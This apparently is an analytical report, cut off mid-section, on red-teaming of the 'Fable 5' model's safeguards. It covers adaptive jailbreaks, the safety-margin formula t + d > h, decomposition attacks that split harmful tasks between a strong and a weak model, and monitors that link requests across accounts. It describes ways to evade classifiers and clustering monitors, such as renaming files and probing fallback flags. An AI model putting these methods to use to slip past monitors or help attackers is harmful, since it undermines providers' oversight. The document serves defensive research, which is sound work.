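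Other tests suggest that feedback helps attackers. One of Anthropic's partners tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful cybersecurity requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of them, whereas the UK institute developed its own jailbreak and got answers within hours. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (Franco, 2026) found a similar difference using four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests across ten kinds of harm. A panel of three AI judges checked every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's responses.

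Franco concludes that even the best-tested models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". That is a fair warning about AI models in general, but it applies less to Fable's fallback, because the study covers many kinds of harm and Fable's new classifiers cover only a few subjects. An adaptive attack can also use the wording of an answer, which contains much more information than a flag.

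Trajectory Labs tested whether a published bypass technique worked on these safeguards. In about five days, it found no universal jailbreak with it, although it got answers to some single questions and made limited progress on agentic tasks. Five days is a short trial, but the result shows that a technique that works against one well-defended system does not necessarily work against another.

Anthropic repeated its automated test for Fable 5.1 in September, with revised tasks and eight runs per model, and found it about as robust as Fable 5. Gray Swan, a security company, ran its own automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information on two of the dual-use questions. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts without getting anything it could turn into a weapon. Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe class.

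### The Amazon report and the safety margin

Whether a bypass matters depends on what it unlocks. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. A more serious dispute of the same kind led to Fable 5's suspension in June.

Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. After learning of the researchers' report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after their release. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could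 not reliably check nationality in real time, the company suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that the bypass had reached nothing dangerous. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. An attacker would therefore have gained nothing by using the Amazon technique for these tasks instead of using the fallback model or a competitor's model directly.

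Because of the safety margin, the classifier also blocks some harmless requests. In the counting example, suppose requests are dangerous only if they contain more than 600 technical terms, but the provider sets the limit at 300, leaving a margin of 300. An attacker who finds the exact limit gains nothing harmful, because everything below it is safe. To do damage, the attacker needs a trick that hides more than 300 terms from the classifier. A trick that hides 200 lets through requests with up to 500 terms, which are still harmless, while one that hides 400 lets through requests with up to 700, some of which are dangerous.

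If t is the limit, h the point where harm begins and d the amount a trick can hide, the attacker succeeds only when

t + d > h

A wider margin lowers t, so the attacker needs a larger d. Anthropic calls a bypass that stays mostly within the margin a minor jailbreak, and counts the Amazon technique as one. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets past the margin for one specific behaviour. The margin offers little protection against a universal jailbreak, which can hide almost any request from the classifier.

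Anthropic has published a detailed list of what its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to do, so an attacker can learn the intended boundary without sending any requests. Fable 5 was supposed to block uses that help attackers far more than defenders, such as making ransomware, and risky professional work such as penetration testing and exploit development. It was supposed to allow debugging, patching known flaws and studying malware. Low-risk tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find, fell in between. Anthropic preferred to allow many of these but blocked a large share as part of a safety margin. An attacker therefore learns from flags mainly where the classifier departs from the published list.

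The argument that the bypass was minor is convincing for the outputs in Amazon's report, but less so for the technique itself. Weaker models could match what the researchers obtained, but someone else might have been able to use the same technique to obtain something worse. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to its strongest models. It also reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Both claims come from Anthropic's announcement, written as it was bringing the model back.

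Later events fit its account. Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, so it may now allow much of what the Amazon researchers needed a bypass to do in June, though not writing exploits.

Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, to help companies and governments agree on when a jailbreak calls for action. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and is based on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can find it. A jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools scores 0 overall. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that revealed it in December 2021, before other tools could find it, would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score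 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would also score 0. A scale like this could prevent another suspension over a harmless finding, but someone would have to test other models quickly and credibly to assign the first score. In June, the model was unavailable for more than two weeks while Anthropic, Amazon and the government reviewed the evidence.

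### Making probes harder and more expensive

Anthropic charges for some early refusals to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. According to Anthropic, the charge applies to flags for biology, frontier model development and extraction of reasoning, where it measures few false positives. Early refusals for cybersecurity are free. This is fair to honest programmers, whom the cybersecurity classifier often flags by mistake, but an attacker looking for hacking help also pays nothing for a probe that is flagged before any output.

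The charge is also small for short questions. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens, so a refused biology question of 500 tokens costs half a cent. The public bug bounty received 100,000 attempts, and that many such questions would cost $500. But a refused request with 100,000 tokens of earlier conversation costs up to $1, so the same number of attempts would cost up to $100,000, although discounts for text that the API has already processed would reduce the bill considerably. The charge probably deters automated attacks on long agentic tasks more than it deters a search for one forbidden answer. Anthropic has published no figures on whether the charge has reduced probing.

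Refused requests also count against a customer's rate limits, and with fallback each attempt counts against the limit of the model that ran it. This slows an attacker with one account but does less against an attacker with many, and Anthropic reports that groups trying to copy its models often use thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic has not published measurements of how rate limits affect probing either.

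Data retention is meant to help Anthropic find attacks that its classifiers miss at the time. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers who could previously avoid retention. It promised to use the data only for safety, log all human access, and delete almost all of the data after that period. Staff can search these records for new jailbreaks and link requests over time to find attacks spread across many of them. An attacker who probes slowly enough could outlast the 30 days, unless Anthropic has already noticed something and kept a record.

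Business customers objected to the policy, and Anthropic changed it in September. Under a new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers store the data on cloud infrastructure they control, and by default their own staff do any human review. Anthropic planned to phase it in from the autumn. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention. That may be a reasonable risk with large, known companies, but it leaves less evidence if someone misuses one of their accounts. Anthropic has not reported how many attacks it has caught through retained data.

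Account signals could make probing less reliable. If a classifier is stricter with new or suspicious accounts, an attacker who has used one account to learn which requests it flags may get different results with another. Anthropic has published no results on how the account signals it uses for Opus 5 and 5.5 affect attackers.

Of these measures, only retraining has a published effect on an attack. The classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it produces more false positives in routine coding. Before launch, Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt an attack built for an earlier version of the safeguards, which also suggests that retraining hinders attacks. The published figures for the August and September updates show fewer interruptions but don't measure resistance to attack.

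A figure of 99% for a known technique also doesn't show how well the classifier will handle the next one, so retraining depends on Anthropic hearing about new attacks and acting on them. In June it opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. A security researcher disputes how well this works, according to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report published on 5 December. The researcher, who described several ways around the protections of Anthropic's chatbots in July, says that a jailbreak still works and that the company has not answered emails about it.

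## Splitting a harmful task between models

In a decomposition attack, an attacker splits a harmful task into parts that look too harmless for a classifier to flag, has an AI model answer them separately, and combines the answers. Criminals and spies already use this method. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which hackers split their intrusions into many requests to Claude that each seemed plausible in isolation.

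Fallback gives an attacker a second model to work with, and the attacker might be able to use it together with the stronger model to do something that neither would do alone.

### Two safe models, one unsafe pair

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) argued in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that testing models one at a time misses the danger of an attacker splitting a harmful task between them. Many harmful tasks contain a part that is hard but harmless and a part that is harmful but easy. A leading model can do the hard part and has no reason to refuse it, and a weak model with little safety training will do the harmful part. Neither would complete the whole task alone, because the strong model refuses and the weak one isn't capable enough. Both would therefore pass a safety test, and the attacker doesn't have to jailbreak either of them.

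Suppose a pupil has to write a letter in French for homework. A tutor with excellent French refuses to do pupils' homework. The pupil's younger brother will do whatever he is asked but knows little French. The pupil asks the tutor for a sample letter about a trip to Lyon, which is a reasonable request, then has the brother change the city and the names.

Jones and colleagues call it manual decomposition when a person decides how to divide a harmful task between models. In automated decomposition, the weak model does the planning. It writes a few harmless tasks that resemble the harmful one, a stronger model solves them, and the weak model then completes the harmful task with those solutions in its prompt.

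Jones and colleagues also define the attack formally. The attacker has a set of models and a test r, where r(o) = 1 if an output o is the harmful thing the attacker wants. At each turn, the attacker looks at everything so far, picks a model and writes a prompt. The attacker wins if some output passes the test within N turns. Ordinary safety testing covers the case where the set contains only one model. Adding a second model helps the attacker only if it has a strength the first one lacks.

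The main experiment used 300 programming tasks in which the attacker wanted a working program with a deliberate security hole. A Claude 3 model wrote a secure program, and another model edited it to add the hole. GPT-4 judged whether the result worked and contained the hole. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model at the time, never succeeded by itself. The table shows the success rates when it wrote the secure program and another model edited it.

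| Model making the harmful edit | Alone, in one step | Alone, with the task split | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama 2 70B's success rate rose the most, from about 3% to 43%. The effect was smaller for models that could already do some of the tasks. Opus roughly doubled Mistral 7B's success rate and raised Mixtral's by six percentage points. Splitting the task without a second model helped little and made the two Mistral models worse, so the gains came from Opus's code and not from the splitting.

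Image models gave a similar result. DALL-E 3 drew clothed people in unrealistic settings, and an older open model edited the pictures to make them nude. This worked 30% of the time, compared with at most 2% for either model alone.

In a test of automated decomposition on 130 hacking scripts, Mixtral wrote a working script 10.8% of the time by itself and 21.5% of the time after seeing Opus's solutions to three related, harmless tasks.

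These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The models are old, and another AI model graded all the code. Brown and colleagues add that later models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet do not refuse the paper's example hacking tasks, so those tasks are a poor test of whether splitting gets around refusals.

### Questions that strong models refuse

To build a better test, Brown and colleagues generated thousands of multiple-choice questions and kept those that small open models got wrong, well-guarded models refused, and capable models without such guards answered the same way. About 1% met all three criteria, 50 in biology and 15 in cybersecurity. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote harmless-looking sub-questions, sent them to a strong model and worked out a final answer from the replies.

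When asked directly, GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of the biology questions correctly because it refused nearly all of them. With splitting, the attacker got 45.3% right, or 50.6% after the team trained the small model to write better sub-questions. With the best conventional jailbreak, the attacker got 18.7%. On Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, the best jailbreak worked about as well as splitting.

The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% exaggerates how much GPT-5 helped, because refusals count as wrong answers, while guessing among the four options would score 25%. The small model scored between 28% and 33% when it answered its own sub-questions. Compared with that, GPT-5 added about 20 percentage points, which is still substantial help from a model that refuses almost every question in the set.

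Accuracy rose with the number of sub-questions in a test that paired Mixtral 8x22B with GPT-4.1. To check whether splitting just gives models more time to think, the team also tried it on ordinary biology questions that the strong model was willing to answer, and accuracy fell. The attacker therefore gains from the strong model's knowledge, and splitting is worthwhile only when the strong model would refuse to answer the full question directly.

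The gain also depends on how good the attacker's own model is. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger open model, got 68% right alone, 78% with GPT-5's help and 88% with Gemini 2.5's. Qwen3-235B got 73% right alone and gained nothing from GPT-5, but Gemini 2.5 raised it to 85%. Llama 3.1 405B went from 34% to 71% with GPT-5, but it had refused many of the questions when working alone, and an attacker can remove an open model's refusal training with modest effort.

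The gains in cybersecurity were modest. Brown and colleagues attribute this partly to models refusing far fewer cybersecurity questions, which gives an attacker less reason to split them. The result is also weak evidence because it rests on only 15 questions.

### Agents that carry out the parts

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested AI agents on carrying out harmful tasks, which is harder than answering questions about them. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 such tasks, including stealing documents, falsifying audit records and altering invoices. The tasks are set in a simulated company with a database, code repository, file store and chat system.

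The team began with 101 attack outlines written by hand, each showing which steps depend on which others, and filled in the details automatically. GPT-4o then split each task into three to nine steps, with an average of six. The agent received the steps one at a time, and the team cleared the agent's conversation between steps, as if each request came from a new account. Only the agent's changes to files and databases carried over. Three safety filters that were not used to build the benchmark rated about 97% of the steps harmless.

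| Agent | Refused the whole task | Refused at least one step | Completed the attack in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 64.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 68.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 32.0% |

The first six agents completed at most 2.8% of the attacks when given the task in one piece. Splitting the task raised that to between 43% and 68%. Errors caused by lack of skill, such as malformed commands or wrong values copied from an earlier step, accounted for 68% to 97% of the remaining failures across the seven agents.

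Opus 5's completion rate on the split tasks was 25 percentage points lower than that of the much smaller Haiku 4.5, but its refusal rate was only about 8 points higher, so refusals can explain only part of the difference. After reading the transcripts, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed the lower success rates of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to overthinking. If they are right, the protection that overthinking provides could disappear as models improve.

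Tasks with more steps were not consistently easier or harder, whereas in the biology test more sub-questions helped the attacker. This is probably because an extra answer gives the attacker more information, while an extra action is another chance to make a mistake. When GPT-5-mini failed through lack of skill, it made its first error in the last third of the steps more than half the time.

DecompBench shows that splitting a harmful task can get around a model's refusals even when the same agent carries out every step. It does not measure how much adding a second, compliant model would help.

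### How much the answering model matters

In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an open model with its refusal training removed to turn each of 600 harmful goals into five harmless-looking questions and later combine the answers. They varied only the model that answered the questions. Four AI judges then compared the results in pairs and chose the one that would help more with the harmful goal. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, the larger models' answers tended to produce the more useful result.

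Only complete refusals made a difference. A partial refusal can still contain something the attacker can use. DeepSeek's model refused 11% of the questions outright, and the judges rated its combined answers less harmful. GPT-5.2 refused fewer than 2% outright and partially refused 19%, and its results were still competitive with the other models'.

Liao and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of why better models might be riskier here. Let R be the chance that the combined answers are harmful, and R* the same chance for an ideal model that answers exactly as its training data would suggest. With k questions, and Δ measuring how far the real model's answers are from the ideal ones,

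|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2)

If k is 5 and Δ is 0.02, the risks R and R* differ by at most 0.22. As the model improves, Δ shrinks and R must move closer to R*, which may be high if the training data contain the scattered pieces of something dangerous.

The theorem's mathematics is sound, but its limit is too loose to be very informative about real models, so the experiment is better evidence. Δ applies to a whole answer, so it grows with length. A gap of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over a 500-token answer. The limit on the difference between two probabilities is then 3.5, although they can never differ by more than 1.

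### What fallback adds to the attack

Fallback sends the parts of a task that look harmless to the stronger model and the parts that look harmful to the weaker one, much as the attacker in Jones and colleagues' paper would. This is dangerous only if the stronger model answers the hard part, the weaker model carries out the harmful part, and the attacker gains something from having the provider route the work between them.

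Whether the stronger model answers the parts of a split task depends on how broadly the classifier flags requests. The parts are hard to catch by looking for bad intent. Brown and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, an open safety filter, on sub-questions from harmful and harmless biology questions. Given one of each, it rated the one from the harmful question as more suspicious about 60% of the time (chance would be 50%). Training on examples of the attack raised this to 76%. A provider whose classifier cannot tell such questions apart can still protect itself by flagging nearly everything on the subject.

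When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it routed requests to a fallback model simply because they were about biology, so many harmless-looking parts of a weapons project would have gone there too. According to Anthropic, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the fallback model after the August update. An attacker would most want the stronger model's answers in those subjects.

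If a task has six parts and each independently has a 90% chance of getting past the classifier, the stronger model answers all six 53% of the time. At 50%, it answers all six less than 2% of the time. Real parts share a subject, so they tend to pass or fail together. An attacker also may not need the stronger model to answer every part. In Brown and colleagues' test, GPT-5 answered only 48% of the sub-questions, and its answers still raised the attacker's score considerably.

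Broad classifiers protect less well in cybersecurity, because much of the work useful to an attacker is ordinary programming. Anthropic's list of cybersecurity uses includes secure coding among those its classifiers should allow. In the vulnerable-program attack, the stronger model, Fable 5, would only write a secure program, and another model would then add the vulnerability. The classifier could stop this only by blocking programming in general.

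Fallback differs most from the original argument in whether the weaker model complies with harmful requests. Jones and colleagues needed one that does, but the Opus models have safeguards of their own. The experiment on vulnerable programs included pairs that resemble a fallback system, with one guarded Claude model editing another's code. Haiku succeeded 4% of the time with Opus's code, and Sonnet never did. On the hacking scripts, Haiku succeeded 13.1% of the time with Opus's help, compared with 10.8% when it split the task and solved all the parts itself. Combining two guarded models from the same company helps an attacker little, because both tend to refuse the same part.

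Today's Opus models may be more useful to an attacker who splits a task between models than those of 2024 were, since Anthropic's automated attacker often got past Opus 4.8's safeguards on simple offensive tasks. But an attacker with an open-weight model can remove its refusal training, run it in private and keep it indefinitely. Opus is the better choice only for harmful subtasks that are too hard for the best open-weight model and that Opus won't refuse. Some subtasks probably meet both conditions, but an attacker can send those to Opus directly.

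Fallback saves the attacker effort, particularly in a long task, because Opus receives the conversation so far. But an attack can succeed without this shared context. The DecompBench agents had no memory of earlier steps and still completed up to 68% of the attacks, because the files and databases contained the information they needed.

Shared context also makes the attack easier to detect, because the classifiers can assess all the parts together. A careful attacker would use separate conversations, and perhaps separate accounts, but would then lose the shared context that fallback provides. A provider can try to link those requests, although *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) warns that stronger protection of this kind can block more legitimate requests.

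Fallback therefore adds little to an attack that is already possible without it. Combining Fable with an open-weight model is more serious, and replacing fallback with refusal would not prevent it, because the attacker uses only the Fable answers that the classifier let through. If the attacker had no good substitute for Opus, a refusal would leave a gap in the plan, and the DeepSeek result suggests that such gaps reduce the harm.

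### Tasks that do not split well

The argument fails when the hard part of a task is recognisably harmful. Writing an exploit for a modern browser is the clearest case. An attacker can ask Fable to debug the crash and an open-weight model to write the exploit, but writing the exploit is the part that requires Fable's capability.

An attacker could try to get around the routing with automated decomposition, asking the stronger model to solve related, harmless problems for the weaker one to learn from. This doubled Mixtral's success rate on hacking scripts, though nearly four in five attempts still failed. It should work less well for advanced exploits, because the most instructive related problems are also exploits, and the classifier should flag those too.

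Some tasks are hard to divide because the main difficulty is coordinating the steps. In a long biology project, someone has to notice an unexpected result, work out what it means for earlier decisions and change the plan. If Fable's advantage over Opus 5 in biology lies mainly in such work, as Anthropic suggests, an attacker who asks Fable only isolated questions loses most of that advantage. DecompBench cannot measure how common hard-to-divide tasks are, because Kothamasu and colleagues chose tasks that divide into steps.

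Pairing also helps attackers little when their own model is too weak or too strong. Llama 2 13B could rarely make the harmful edit even when given Opus's finished program, while Qwen3-235B already had enough knowledge that GPT-5 added nothing. The stronger model helps attackers most when their own model falls between these extremes. As open-weight models improve, more of them will be able to use a stronger model's answers, but attackers will need those answers less often unless the leading models improve just as fast.

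### The missing test on a live system

No published study appears to have tested splitting a harmful task between a stronger model and its fallback in a deployed system. Kothamasu and colleagues tested Opus 5, which has a fallback model for cybersecurity, but they evaluated each agent individually. Nearly half of their tasks involve audit tampering or financial crime, and Anthropic treats general financial crime as outside the scope of its cybersecurity classifiers. The low refusal rates after splitting are therefore a poor guide to how often Fable's classifiers would flag the parts of a browser exploit or a virology project.

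Outside researchers may also miss the fallback model altogether. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that most independent evaluators of Fable 5 used the API, where fallback is off by default. Those who used Claude Code had to search its logs to find which tasks the fallback model, Opus 4.8, had answered. Franco attacked both models, but with jailbreaks.

In the closest experiment, reported in *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) simulated a different attack, in which malicious instructions are hidden in material that an agent reads. They used logs of earlier runs to estimate what would happen if a model that noticed such an instruction handed the job to a fallback model. An attacker who knew which model was answering could tailor the wording to it, which lowered the rate at which GPT-5.4 recognised the instructions by 19.6 percentage points.

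In the simulation, the same attack reduced warnings in every case, but it raised the estimated harm with some fallback models and lowered it with others. A likely explanation is that some fallback models handle the malicious instruction less safely than the original model, so a missed warning leaves the task with the safer model. The same could happen with a split task, and measuring how often the classifier flags the parts would not reveal it.

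A direct test would run the same harmful tasks under three conditions. The attacker would have an open-weight model and Fable with fallback in the first, the same two models but with Fable refusing flagged requests in the second, and only the open-weight model in the third. Comparing the first two would show how much fallback adds, and comparing the last two would show how much Fable contributes even when it refuses every flagged request. The evidence so far suggests that the second difference would be larger, at least in cybersecurity, where the classifiers let through so much ordinary programming.

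## Tracking a task across requests and accounts

A classifier that judges one request at a time cannot stop an attack in which every request is harmless. Liao and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to sell fake concert tickets and asks separately about ticket security features, printing images at home, photos for online listings, and resale websites. A photographer might ask the printing question in exactly the same words, so the classifier must give both people the same result. Better training would not help, because the text of the request contains no sign of the fraud.

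A stateful defence stores earlier requests, groups those that seem related, and judges each group as a whole. The four ticket questions look much more suspicious when judged together. How hard they are to group depends on whether the attacker asks them in one conversation, in several, or from different accounts.

### One conversation

In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a lightweight sequential monitor, a small language model that rereads the conversation whenever a message arrives and judges what the requests would accomplish together. They reported that it worked well even with cheap models. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) used Chen's data to simulate conversations in which a user leads an AI agent through a task step by step, and tested monitors of this type on them. The harmful tasks had a median of seven steps.

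With thresholds set to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations, a sequential monitor caught 95.6% of the harmful ones. A monitor that saw only the agent's current message caught 78.4%, which is surprisingly high for attacks that are supposed to look harmless at each step, so some steps were probably suspicious on their own. The 10% false-positive limit is also generous, at more than twice the share of sessions that involved a fallback when Fable 5 launched.

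The monitor was much worse at flagging at the right moment. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as well timed only if it came between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the final act. In one simulated conversation, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, starts sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68, so a well-timed flag had to come between messages 25 and 68. The sequential monitor did this in 16.6% of harmful conversations, and nearly all its mistimed flags came too early. The scoring is a little strict, since many of these early flags fell on the user's request just before the agent acted on it. But the best design tested, which first extracts suspicious passages and then scores them, reached only 49.5%.

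Small models are good enough to monitor conversations. A monitor with 2 billion parameters ranked harmful conversations above harmless ones at least 90% of the time. Most of the computation goes to rereading earlier messages. A conversation of 20 messages with 500 tokens each contains 10,000 tokens, but a monitor that rereads everything after each message processes 105,000. With 40 messages, the conversation contains 20,000 tokens and the monitor processes 410,000. Running the monitor only after the agent acts would reduce this computation.

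A monitor can also warn the main model instead of blocking the user. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) describes a separate model that does this and reports that it reduced the success of multi-turn attacks by 51.2%.

### Several sessions of one user

If the attacker opens a new conversation for each question, the provider first has to find the related ones. Ordinary text search matches questions by meaning, so it can miss the ticket questions, which have little in common. Liao and colleagues split 600 harmful goals into five questions each in their attack experiment. To link such questions, they trained a small search model to place questions from the same task close together. For each new question, the model retrieves the nearest earlier ones, and a language model judges them together.

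They tested this defence on Chen's data rather than their own 600 goals. After another model had reworded the questions, the top ten search results contained 64.9% of the other questions from the same task. The best alternative found 58.8%, although it was more than 25 times as large.

The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, recognised 49.5% of the questions that came from harmful tasks when it was given one retrieved question, and 76.5% when it was given five. About 91% of its flags were correct. If half the test questions came from harmful tasks, it also flagged about 7% of those from harmless tasks, which would be far too many for a system that refuses flagged requests. Even when the researchers supplied five questions from the same task, the judge recognised only 77.5%, so better search alone would add little. A larger judge, Qwen3-14B, wrongly flagged fewer questions but recognised only 58.5% of those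 from harmful tasks with the same search model.

Liao and colleagues then hid the questions among 50,000 messages from real users. The top search result still came from the right task 95.7% of the time. Adding five similar-looking questions from other tasks for each test question lowered this to 77.2%. Other people working on similar things are therefore a bigger problem than the volume of traffic. Searching a single user's history should be easier than searching this pool, except perhaps for a user such as a security company, whose staff ask similar questions all day.

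### Many accounts

Anthropic uncovered the 2025 espionage campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions after the fact. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that attempts this as requests arrive. An ordinary monitor first scores each request for suspicion. The system then converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and clusters it with similar requests from any account. If a cluster collects enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse the current request. The system compares each request with the centres of the clusters instead of with every earlier request, so it adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

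For the test, one model split hacking exercises among GPT-5.2 agents in separate accounts and described each part as routine engineering. The researchers mixed these conversations with harmless ones.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
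| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor did modestly better in both settings. Both monitors caught fewer attacks at a low false-alarm rate when there was more harmless traffic. A real provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

Six testers with full access to the system then attacked it for two months. They found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could split one attack across several clusters, and that ambiguous requests stayed in the clusters too long and caused false alarms. The team changed the design in response. The testers also found that the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tried variants of the same jailbreak from different accounts. The monitor is therefore a plausible defence against people who probe a classifier to find its decision boundary.

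### When the provider cannot link the accounts

Suppose the ticket fraud needs three answers, and the fraudster uses a different account to ask for each one. In the same week, 300 honest users ask for the same answers, 100 for each.

If the provider judges each account separately, the attack gets through because no account has more than one piece. If it pools all accounts, the pool contains all three pieces almost at once, and 300 innocent people look like part of a fraud. To be certain of stopping the attack, the provider must withhold one of the answers from everyone, which blocks 100 honest users.

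*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* turns this trade-off into a theorem. It applies when the attacker's requests look just like honest ones, in their content and in the accounts that send them. If the attacker tries once for each answer, even a perfect defender cannot push the attack's success rate below

1 − B/D

B is the number of honest requests the provider is willing to block, on average. D is the smallest number of honest requests for any one needed answer, which is 100 in the example. If the provider may block 1% of the 300 honest requests, B is 3, and the attack succeeds at least 97% of the time.

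The theorem holds because the provider sees exactly the same thing whether the three accounts belong to one fraudster or to three strangers, so it must act the same way in both cases. A better classifier could identify exactly what each answer is useful for, but it still couldn't identify who will combine the answers.

Retries help the attacker. If the provider blocks at random, the attacker can ask again. If it blocks consistently, honest users who ask again get blocked again, which uses up the allowance faster. In the example, the attacker has a 98.5% chance of success against the best possible defence with two attempts per answer, and 99.4% with five. However, retries alone do not change the result if the provider limits the share of people it blocks completely instead of the share of requests it blocks.

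In the study, researchers at Johns Hopkins University tested real defences on 91 synthetic hacking tasks. The tasks needed 365 pieces of code in total, and the researchers collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. A defence could block at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The table shows some of the results when the attacker had one attempt per piece.

| Defence | Attack success | Matching harmless requests blocked |
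|---|---|---|
| Clustering across accounts, adapted from Brown, Bhargav and colleagues | 100% | 0% |
| Sequential monitor, adapted from Chen and colleagues | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Exact knowledge of each piece, accounts judged separately | 100% | 0% |
| Exact knowledge of each piece, all accounts pooled | 0% | 22.3% |
| Knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

The last defence is impossible in practice because it uses information that no provider has. None of the ten policies the team compared reliably stopped attacks while staying within both limits. Most of the scoring methods were good at telling the relevant pieces from unrelated traffic, but they could not tell an attacker's request for a piece from an honest one, so any threshold strict enough to stop the attacks also blocked too many honest users. The clustering defence stayed within the limits only by blocking nothing. It had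 done better in its creators' test, where the harmless traffic did not include requests for the same pieces.

Defence is easier if honest users have stable, recognisable accounts and attackers have new ones. An ideal defender could then stop every attack limited to one attempt while blocking about 0.8% of the matching requests. But with a similar limit on blocking, attack success rose to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. Attackers can also learn which combinations of wording and account get through. In a simulation, an attacker who saw only whether each request passed succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who never adapted. A visible fallback gives attackers the same information.

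These results may be too pessimistic for some kinds of misuse, because nobody knows how many honest users ask for the same pieces in real traffic. When the team kept only one matching harmless request for each of the attacker's, the sequential monitor cut attack success to 39.8% on unfamiliar tasks, but success rose to 84.2% when the attacker had five attempts. A provider should therefore find it easier to stop someone assembling parts of an advanced browser exploit, which few people ask about, than someone who needs ordinary networking code.

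### What providers disclose

OpenAI has published the most about tracking risk across conversations. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT can consult in rare, high-risk situations involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others. In OpenAI's tests spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. At the time, the company said only that it might explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

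By September, OpenAI was using wider context in cybersecurity too. *Path to Astra* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards handle context across conversations better than earlier ones did, and that the monitoring systems look at more context for high-risk users. OpenAI's stricter refusal policy for higher-risk accounts rules out most of the dual-use security work that Astra normally allows. The concern, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is that a user can combine permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into a harmful workflow.

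None of these documents describes how OpenAI links accounts, or reports how often it wrongly puts a user in the higher-risk group. Anthropic has disclosed less about linking requests. It retains data for 30 days partly for this purpose, but has not described a system that links requests as they arrive.

### The cost in privacy

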